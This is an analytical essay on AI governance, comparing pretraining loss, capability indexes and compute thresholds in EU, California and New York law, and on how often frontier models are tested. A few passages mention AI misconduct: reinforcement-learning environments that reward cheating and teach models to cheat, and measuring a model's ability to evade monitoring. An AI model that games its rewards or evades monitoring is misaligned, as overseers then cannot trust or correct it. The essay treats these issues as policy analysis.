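### Why didn't the capability indexes speed up too?

If lower loss brings greater ability, then a sevenfold acceleration in the rate at which loss falls should be visible in what models can do. METR found no matching acceleration in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index.

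Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason in a note of 5 December. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less reviewed than its research reports. As Techkoll explains, the researchers think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example when reasoning at length before answering. Both indexes let models use extra tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher even if its loss stays the same. The contributions of lower loss and better token use have varied over time across OpenAI's models.

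An invented example shows how the two could add up to a steady trend:

| Period | Index points a year from lower loss | Index points a year from better use of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 2026 | 11 | 4 | 15 |

The loss would show a dramatic break in 2026, but the index would not. The explanation's weakness is that it requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. That could be a coincidence, or a company could have moved staff and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. Researchers could test the explanation by limiting every model to very short answers. If it is right, scores under that limit should have started rising faster in early 2026.

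Anthropic shows nearly the opposite pattern. METR estimated that the company's score on its own capability index had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025, but the change in Anthropic's loss is less clear than the change in OpenAI's. A forecaster with only the loss curves would have picked the wrong company when asked whose models' measured abilities were most clearly accelerating.

### Anthropic's reply

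Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The most serious is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The figures are in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary:

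| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

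Loss predicts performance better when models have had similar post-training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored ten points higher. This fits Kaplan's view that loss is a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining but a poor one of its strength at the end of all training.

Kaplan also objects that developers could game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he argues that a developer could, with almost no downside, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could be extremely capable. A small change could be enough to get round a real limit. For example, a tokenizer that splits the test code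 into 3% fewer tokens would raise the loss per token from 0.70 to 0.72, which is outside Pachocki's range. Measuring loss per character would prevent that trick, but not the others.

Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make progress. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks its models train on. The company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. An environment that rewards cheating teaches the model to cheat, whereas pretraining on ordinary text does not directly reward any behaviour.

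Kaplan would keep tracking loss but also measure a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan thinks these measures would work well with Dario Amodei's proposal that developers wait for a period before using a new model to build stronger ones.

Kaplan's measurements are closer to what people fear than pretraining loss is. Developers would also usually lose more by gaming them, because a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to show that it scores well, while customers don't care about its pretraining loss. But developers can take these measurements only once they have a model to test. They can forecast loss from smaller runs, so a limit on loss could stop a training run before it starts.

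The additional measures would not solve the problem of trust either. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, as oaoage notes. A loss of 0.70 at OpenAI has no known equivalent at Anthropic. The AECI also relies mostly on tests that Anthropic keeps private. Whichever measure developers choose, someone outside the company has to check it. Kaplan's post mentions evaluators working inside AI companies. The Rupture Brief reports that neither of OpenAI's two essays includes outside checks.

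### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

Kaplan's examples show that models can improve a lot without any fall in loss. Ivanov estimated how much they usually do, using the same 19 open-weight models. All of them were reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer, and fitted a formula of this kind:

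ECI = a − b × (loss) + c × (release date in years)

The constant c is the number of points models gain each year if their loss stays the same. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress (interval 35% to 75%) would have happened even if their loss had not changed.

Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the rate of progress. After three years under such a limit, models would still have gained about 21 points, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, because the open-weight developers spent part of their budgets on lowering loss, and Kaplan predicts that developers under a limit would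 put that money into reinforcement learning instead.

Halving the pace could still be worthwhile. If developers need two years to build better monitoring, models might gain 14 points in that time instead of 27. But it would be a mistake to assume that a given loss always carries the same level of danger.

### Did anyone predict what would appear at 0.76?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). He meant that nobody had predicted which abilities a model would have at a given loss.

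Loss is easier to forecast than the arrival of new abilities, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4. Scaling laws relate loss to compute, not time, so the 2026 acceleration doesn't show that they failed. It does show how wrong a forecast could be if it treated loss as a function of the date.

Yudkowsky's remark concerns the harder task of forecasting which abilities a model will have at a given loss. As a claim about every ability, it is too strong, because Snell and colleagues did predict the loss at which models would begin to solve some school-level problems. But they allowed an error of up to 0.1, and the gap between 0.76 and 0.68 is only 0.08. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured loss on different text. Even so, a developer could hardly use a method with that margin to decide whether to stop at 0.70 or carry on to 0.68.

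For research mathematics, Yudkowsky appears to be right. Nobody publicly forecast before 2026 that a model would begin making major discoveries at a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's code. OpenAI may have done so privately, but in his post Pachocki presents the figure as something the company observed.

Matching an ability to a loss after the ability has appeared is much easier than forecasting it, and is much weaker evidence. Loss has fallen over the years while abilities have grown, so anyone can look up the loss at which a particular ability appeared, just as they could look up the date or the number of chips OpenAI owned at the time. The match also fails for the reasoning models. Someone could link o3's skill at competition mathematics to a loss of 0.90, but GPT-4o had practically the same loss and was far worse at it. The model at 0.76 may likewise owe its discoveries partly to post-training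 and long reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Pachocki's expectation of transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 is a real forecast, because OpenAI made it public before announcing any model in that range. It would be wrong if a model at 0.68 could do nothing important that earlier models couldn't. But Pachocki does not name an ability or define "transformative", and with AI already proving famous theorems, almost any next model could seem to confirm the prediction. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made the same complaint about general claims of emergence.

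A shared limit on pretraining loss could work without such a forecast. Developers would only need to believe that a lower loss tends to bring new abilities, that some of these could be dangerous, and that stopping would give them time to find out. The lack of a forecast matters more when they choose where to stop, because the published data don't show that 0.70 is a better limit than 0.73. OpenAI could make a stronger case for a particular limit by listing specific tasks before it trains the next model, stating how likely it thinks a model at 0.70 is to succeed at each, and publishing the results.

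## What does each view imply for compute thresholds?

Legislators want to identify dangerous models before developers train them, when the models can't yet be tested. Several laws therefore use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. These compute thresholds are already in force, mostly at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but limits based on pretraining loss have only been proposed.

### The thresholds in law

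Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under Article 52, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, and classify equally capable models below it as posing systemic risk.

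California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the National Law Review, anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

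New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

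| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, as a definition | Publish a transparency report for each new frontier model; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

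Unlike California's definition, the EU's presumption can be corrected in both directions. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations turns out to be dangerous, the European Commission already has power over it, but it isn't a frontier model under SB 53. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed that power as part of narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

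### What counts towards the total?

Both the EU and California count more than pretraining compute toward their thresholds. SB 53 includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the two together put the model over California's threshold, although neither would alone. Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts synthetic data generation, in which a model writes training text for another model.

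The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another company's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is more than 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning uses.

No law counts the compute a model uses when it answers questions. A user who lets a model reason for a hundred times as long may get much better results, but the total counted by law stays the same. Distillation trains a small model on a large model's outputs, and SB 53 does not clearly count the large model's training towards the small model's total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

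Operations also differ in precision, since chips can work with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. SB 53 counts each operation equally, so two developers could run the same chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ more than fourfold.

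### A first filter or a measure of danger?

Regulators can use a compute threshold as a first filter, to select models for closer examination, or as a measure of danger, to decide what a developer may do with a model. A filter works if the most capable models are mostly above the threshold and the harmless ones mostly below it, even if nobody knows which ability will appear at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Suppose that 100 new models come out in a year and 5 of them are dangerous. A threshold that selects 20 models, including all 5 dangerous ones, is a good filter, because regulators can examine those 20 and clear the other 15. But it would be a poor measure of danger, because three-quarters of the models it selects are harmless.

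The best-known defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Heim and Koessler argue that compute was the most suitable metric for an initial filter, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk. They think crossing a threshold should lead to notification, evaluations and risk assessments, and the results should help determine what safeguards a model needs.

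Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds, as governments have implemented them, are shortsighted and likely to fail. Smaller models often outperform larger, older ones, and better data or prompting can improve a model without adding much training compute. Hooker also argues that these governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities emerge at which scale. She recommends adjusting thresholds over time and combining compute with other measures of risk.

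Hooker's argument about emergence is decisive against a rule that bans models above a certain amount of compute because of what they will supposedly be able to do. It is weaker against a filter that selects models for review, because regulators can examine a model without having predicted its abilities. But it still matters for a filter, because someone has to choose the threshold, and a legislator who picks 10²⁶ is roughly forecasting that few dangerous abilities will appear below it.

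Whether a law uses compute as a filter also depends on what it requires once a model crosses the threshold. In the EU, developers above the threshold evaluate their models, so the law produces better evidence about those models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. If that is the purpose and the threshold misses a model, nobody supervises the model and legislators also learn nothing from it.

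### Capabilities from outside pretraining

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why compute suited regulators well while developers improved models mainly by making pretraining bigger. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments could see who was preparing one. Scaling laws gave them a rough idea of how capable the resulting model would be. Only a few rich companies could afford to compete, so regulators could regulate only those companies.

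Caputo feared that all three advantages would disappear as companies turned to reasoning models. More developers could reach the frontier, by more varied methods, and compute would be a less reliable guide to what their models could do. Caputo recommends more transparency and more government expertise, and says regulators should also monitor data, algorithmic innovation and the compute that models use when answering.

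Part of this worry concerns the wording of the AI Act. Caputo thinks the 10²⁵ threshold may miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators interpret "cumulative" compute quite broadly. Counting training compute requires only a slightly broader reading, because Recital 111 includes methods that enhance a model before deployment, but the objection still applies to long reasoning after deployment.

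Caputo also expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The EU's AI Office has limited staff, and comparing a model's training compute with 10²⁵ FLOP takes far less work than judging whether the model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold therefore helps only if someone looks for such models.

Caputo wrote during what turned out to be a temporary plateau in pretraining, at least at OpenAI. But progress can undermine a compute threshold even when pretraining is going well, because developers also learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

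### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train its models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports him saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, and many far less. These models included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", in the wording that Nesov quotes. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

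The statement covers most of the year's models. Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. The statement also refers to single training runs, so if Anthropic built one model by continuing to train another, the compute counted under SB 53 could be higher than the compute used in the latest run. Outsiders can't check the figures, and Anthropic has an interest in the debate because it has been campaigning for a threshold of 10²⁵.

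Even so, the disclosure is serious evidence against using 10²⁶ alone to find frontier models, and it fits what was already known about other developers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5, which had the highest capability score in August 2025, was below California's threshold when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September. But the estimate could be three times too low, which would put GPT-5 above the threshold.

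By 2026, training compute was a poor guide to a model's capability. In July, Anthropic could not statistically distinguish the capability scores of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Nesov thinks that Opus 5 may have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and suggests about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5, a counterpart of Mythos 5. If those guesses are right, two similarly capable models from the same company are on opposite sides of the 10²⁶ threshold. Grok 4 is also well above the threshold, but GPT-5 surpassed it with far less compute.

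SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. A company with even one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and has to keep publishing its safety framework. But transparency reports are required only for frontier models, so Anthropic could legally release a record-breaking model below the threshold without one. A company that had trained only models below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

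Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. According to 机器之心, he argues that better algorithms now account for most capability gains, so loss is a much better measure of a model's ability than total training compute. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without slowing its research and without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute or research spending may therefore indicate its position better than the compute used in any one training run. The legislation Anthropic (2026) proposed in June is partly consistent with this reasoning. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI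 or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The disclosure also affects proposals for an international agreement to slow AI. backslashN worries that if frontier models take so little compute, secret projects could train them where inspectors do not monitor. Nesov answers that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a secret project would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but a further threefold gain would lower the requirement to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

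### How quickly does a fixed threshold become outdated?

The effect of better methods is easiest to see with an invented example. Suppose that forecasters' best guess is that a dangerous ability will appear at 10^26.5 FLOP, or about 3 × 10²⁶. They are uncertain, so they describe their beliefs with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 26.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, or half an order of magnitude. A 10²⁶ threshold misses the ability if it appears below 26 on this scale:

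(26 − 26.5) / 0.5 = −1

About 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation below the mean, so there is about a 16% chance that the ability appears below the threshold.

Now suppose that developers become three times as efficient each year. Since log₁₀(3) is 0.48, the median falls to 26.02 after one year:

(26 − 26.02) / 0.5 = −0.04

The probability that the threshold misses the ability is now about 48%, up from one in six, even though progress has been perfectly smooth.

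The obvious remedy is to index the threshold, as governments index tax brackets to inflation. If the law divides the threshold by three every year, it falls as fast as the median, and the probability of a miss stays at 16%.

| Years from now | Fixed at 10²⁶ | Fixed at 10²⁵ | Starts at 10²⁶, divided by 3 a year | Starts at 10²⁶, divided by 1.9 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.1% | 16% | 16% |
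| 1 | 48% | 2% | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 82% | 14% | 16% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 45% | 16% | 58% |

These are the chances that the ability can appear in a model below the threshold, not the chances of a disaster. Someone would still have to train such a model and misuse it or lose control of it.

The last column shows what happens if legislators index too slowly. The figure of 1.9 comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

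The true rate at the frontier could be lower, because Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, and their largest models used ten million times less compute than a 10²⁶ run. It could also be higher, because they measured only pretraining with public methods, which excludes companies' private improvements and all gains from reinforcement learning.

Uncertainty about the rate is a poor reason to leave the threshold alone, because keeping it fixed amounts to assuming that the rate is zero. Caputo notes that the 10²⁶ figure appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. At 1.9-fold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train with 2023 methods could be matched with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ three years later. At threefold a year, matching it would take under 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even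 the EU's threshold.

### What if progress jumps?

Indexing works only if efficiency improves at roughly the expected rate. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that someone discovers a training method this year that cuts the compute needed to reach the dangerous ability by a factor of ten. After a year, the 10²⁶ threshold would have a 58% chance of missing the ability, compared with 30% for the indexed threshold and 11% for one fixed at 10²⁵.

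The indexed threshold still has a 16% probability of missing the ability if there is no discovery, but an 84% probability if there is one, a difference that is lost in the average. After a level jump like this, legislators would have to divide the threshold by ten once and could then return to the old rate of indexing, whereas a change of slope would require them to index faster from then on. It might take them years to find out which had happened, so they need a threshold low enough to leave some margin in the meantime.

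Someone who thinks abilities arrive unpredictably should also be less sure where the dangerous one will appear, even without a new discovery. In the example, that means a wider bell curve:

| Uncertainty (standard deviation, in orders of magnitude) | Chance that 10²⁶ misses the ability now | After one year of threefold gains | Threshold that keeps the chance at 5% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost zero | 41% | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
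| 0.5 | 16% | 48% | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.0 | 31% | 49% | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |

A very confident forecaster can set the threshold above 10²⁶ today, while a very uncertain one must set it below a thirtieth of that. But after one year, all three forecasters face nearly the same risk if the threshold stays at 10²⁶. Disagreement about jumps therefore affects where to set the threshold much more than whether to keep updating it.

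Lowering the threshold can't catch every jump. The model in RL Grokking Recipe went from solving almost none of its puzzles to nearly all of them without getting larger, and some reinforcement-learning runs use a tiny amount of compute compared with pretraining. If a small amount of extra training can produce a dangerous ability, no practical compute threshold will catch it. Legislators would need a second trigger based on what the model can do.

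The EU has a capability threshold in the Commission's power to designate models. Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense over time, as the FLOP needed to train dangerous models falls. But the people best placed to test an unreleased model work for its developer. A compute threshold gives earlier notice, while a capability threshold covers models that reach the same ability with less compute. If meeting either threshold brings a model under the law, a developer can't escape supervision merely by training models more efficiently.

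### The cost of catching harmless models

Lower thresholds cover more developers, including smaller ones. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then costs about $139 million, but one of 10²⁵ costs only $14 million, which many startups can afford. More startups will be able to afford such runs as computing gets cheaper. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this growth in coverage "scope creep" and predicts it even at a threshold of 10²⁶.

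The investor David Sacks made the same objection to a federal bill that he attributes to Anthropic. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asks whether 10²⁵ FLOP is still the frontier and warns that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He would have a strong point if the bill dropped the financial tests in Anthropic's June proposal. If it keeps them, his warning seems exaggerated, because the bill would cover a startup only if it also had $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget.

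Sacks and Kaplan also use the word "frontier" for different purposes. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models of the day should rise as the leading companies use more compute, but one meant to cover any model that could cause a certain kind of harm should fall as that harm takes less compute to cause. The AI Act combines both ideas. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which implies raising the threshold over time, but legislators also wanted the threshold to reflect better algorithms, which usually implies lowering it.

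Whether a compute threshold should fall over time depends on the danger. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a better model comes out. The answer is less clear for cyberattacks, since defenders can use the better model to find and repair the flaws that attackers would exploit with the older one. Lawmakers have good reason to let the threshold fall in a law that covers both kinds of danger, at least until defenders have had time to catch up.

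How low the threshold should be depends on what developers must do when a model exceeds it. Suppose that lowering it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would cover 100 more harmless models next year and, as in the first example, reduce the chance of missing the dangerous ability from 48% to 2%, or by 46 percentage points. If registration and reports cost $1 million per model, the total for the harmless models is $100 million, and the lower threshold is worth it if catching the ability would prevent at least about $217 million of harm. If developers instead have to delay each release at a cost of $50 million, the total is $5 billion, and catching the ability would have to prevent at least about $11 billion of harm.

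These figures assume that someone will train a model with the ability and that supervision will prevent the harm, so they overstate the case for a lower threshold. But a requirement that is fifty times as burdensome needs fifty times the benefit to justify it. This supports Heim and Koessler's view that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification and further assessment, with any heavier requirements depending on the results.

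Financial tests make a low threshold cheaper by exempting small companies. If 90 of the 100 extra developers are exempt, the total cost of reporting falls from $100 million to $10 million. But these tests can also exempt dangerous models, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. A revenue test alone could exempt a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover that laboratory but not a small team that copies its methods cheaply.

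In November, California published recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Standards that apply to every company would make it less of a problem if a compute threshold missed a model. But a shutdown order is a more drastic measure than a transparency report, so officials should base it on test results or an actual incident rather than on a compute total.

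California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three criteria favour compute, as Heim and Koessler argued. An indexed threshold would do almost as well, because the Legislature could publish the figures for the next five years in a short table, and developers would know the limit before they reserved chips.

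A capability trigger does worse on the first criterion, since developers can't be sure of a model's score in advance. The Legislature could reduce this uncertainty by using public benchmarks and covering any model that scores at least as high as the weakest model already above the compute threshold. Outsiders could check a model's score once it was available, and a developer whose smaller models already scored close to that level would know that a larger one might be covered. The rule would also need a minimum score. Developers sometimes use a great deal of compute to train a poor model, and without a minimum, one such model could bring hundreds of harmless models under the law.

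## When should a model be evaluated if abilities can arrive suddenly?

A compute threshold determines which models a developer has to test, but not when. A developer that tests only the finished model may already have trained a dangerous model without the security to protect it. But thorough tests are too slow to run every day. The leading developers first handled this by setting an evaluation interval, the maximum effective compute or time allowed between rounds of dangerous-capability tests. The safe length of the interval depends on how suddenly abilities arrive.

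### The first intervals

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) committed the company to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through training, and every three months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) called for tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) had the widest compute interval. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

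All three policies measured effective compute, so both better methods and larger training runs counted toward the interval. A developer that doubled its training compute and became twice as efficient would have reached Anthropic's fourfold limit.

Suppose a new model will finish training with five times the effective compute of the last model tested. A rule that requires a test after each twofold increase means testing 40% and 80% of the way through training. A fourfold rule requires one test, at 80%, and a sixfold rule requires none during the run. Tests during training may understate what the model will soon be able to do, because it has not yet had all of its fine-tuning. Anthropic planned to fine-tune partly trained models briefly before testing them.

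Anthropic also planned for what to do if the intervals between tests proved too long. If a test showed that a model was close to a dangerous level and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training. If the model had already passed that level, staff would immediately lock down access to it, and senior executives would decide whether to delete it.

### What can happen between two tests?

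Suppose that a model family's success rate at a dangerous task follows an S-shaped curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, m is the point where the success rate is 50%, and k is the steepness. The rate is 10% when k × (x − m) equals −ln(9), or about −2.2, and 90% when it equals +2.2. The distance between those points is the transition width:

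transition width = 2 × ln(9) / k = 4.39 / k

A fourfold increase in compute spans log₁₀(4), or 0.60, on the same scale. If k is above about 7.3, the transition is narrower than 0.60, so the model can go from 10% to 90% between two tests. The threshold for k is about 14.6 for OpenAI's twofold interval and 5.6 for Google's sixfold interval.

Whether a steep rise really does slip through depends on where the tests happen to fall. If they fall at random, the chance that the whole rise fits between two of them is 1 − (transition width / interval):

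| Steepness k | Compute needed to go from 10% to 90% | Missed by a 2x interval | Missed by a 4x interval | Missed by a 6x interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29-fold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 7.6-fold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 4.2-fold | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 10 | 2.8-fold | 0% | 27% | 44% |
| 20 | 1.7-fold | 27% | 64% | 72% |

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% with about 14 times as much compute. If it followed this kind of curve, k was about 3.4 and the full transition took a 20-fold increase in compute. A developer testing at every fourfold increase would have run at least two tests during the rise. But OpenAI trained no model of intermediate size, so the real curve could have been much steeper in the middle.

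If a model is evaluated at every fourfold increase in compute, all-or-nothing scoring alone is unlikely to make an ability's entire rise happen between two evaluations. The loss per token would have to fall about 22-fold over that interval, and it falls far more slowly in pretraining. A rise that steep therefore needs another cause. Reinforcement learning is the most obvious candidate, given the sudden jump reported in RL Grokking Recipe.

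### Margins, smaller steps and bigger tests

Developers aimed to get a warning before a dangerous ability arrived. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger a warning while a model would still need about six times its current effective compute to reach the level that worried the company. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the warning at one test and has four times as much effective compute by the next, which leaves it 6 / 4 = 1.5-fold short of that level. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could continue while staff ran the tests.

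Google's plan left a smaller safety margin. It aimed for warning tests that a model would pass at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before reaching the danger level, but it also scheduled tests only once per sixfold increase. In the worst case, a model would just miss the warning threshold on one test and become dangerous by the time of the next.

A margin in compute is hard to build because testers measure success rates and have to convert them into compute. In Anthropic's tests of autonomy, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks set off the alarm. The company reasoned that someone could probably make a model that succeeds 10% of the time much more reliable. If the real danger begins at 90%, an alarm at 10% gives a sixfold margin only if k is below 5.6. If k is 20, the margin is 1.7-fold, which is less than one interval. A developer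 therefore can't promise a particular margin without knowing in advance how steeply the ability will rise.

Forecasting methods don't yet provide that knowledge. Even the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues could predict where an ability would begin at most 4.3-fold in advance, which is short of a sixfold margin.

Testers can also detect more of the curve by using a large test, or many attempts at each question, to measure success rates as low as 0.1%. Going from 0.1% to 90% takes 9.1 / k on the logarithmic scale, about twice the distance from 10% to 90%, so the whole rise can fit within a fourfold interval only if k is above 15. This helps when a small sample would miss a weak ability. It doesn't help if models really score at chance until they reach a threshold, as Du and colleagues found on some exams.

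All-or-nothing scoring can also make an ability seem to arrive suddenly, and scoring each step of a task separately helps with this. Suppose that an attack has ten steps, all of which must work, and that success at each step follows a curve with k = 5. The success rate for the whole attack rises from 10% to 90% with 4.4 times as much compute. Models reach a 10% success rate on the individual steps with only a fifth of the compute they need to reach 10% on the whole attack. If testers score the steps and run a test each time compute quadruples, at least one test will show this partial success before the whole attack reaches 10%.

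Neither method removes the randomness in training. Zhao and colleagues found that runs with identical recipes could produce models with very different abilities, so a developer has to test each model it intends to use and can't rely on tests of another model trained the same way.

### Improvements that use almost no compute

An evaluation interval measured in compute works only if ability grows with compute. In 2023, Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through model performance, such as loss on a test set. But OpenAI's o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o with nearly the same pretraining loss, so a developer that tracked only that loss would have had no reason to test o1.

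This is why the early policies had a second trigger. Anthropic tested every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A calendar trigger suits changes that accumulate, such as a better search tool one month and better training examples the next, none of which would prompt a test by itself. But if someone makes a discovery on a random day, the next scheduled test is six weeks away on average, and can be up to three months away.

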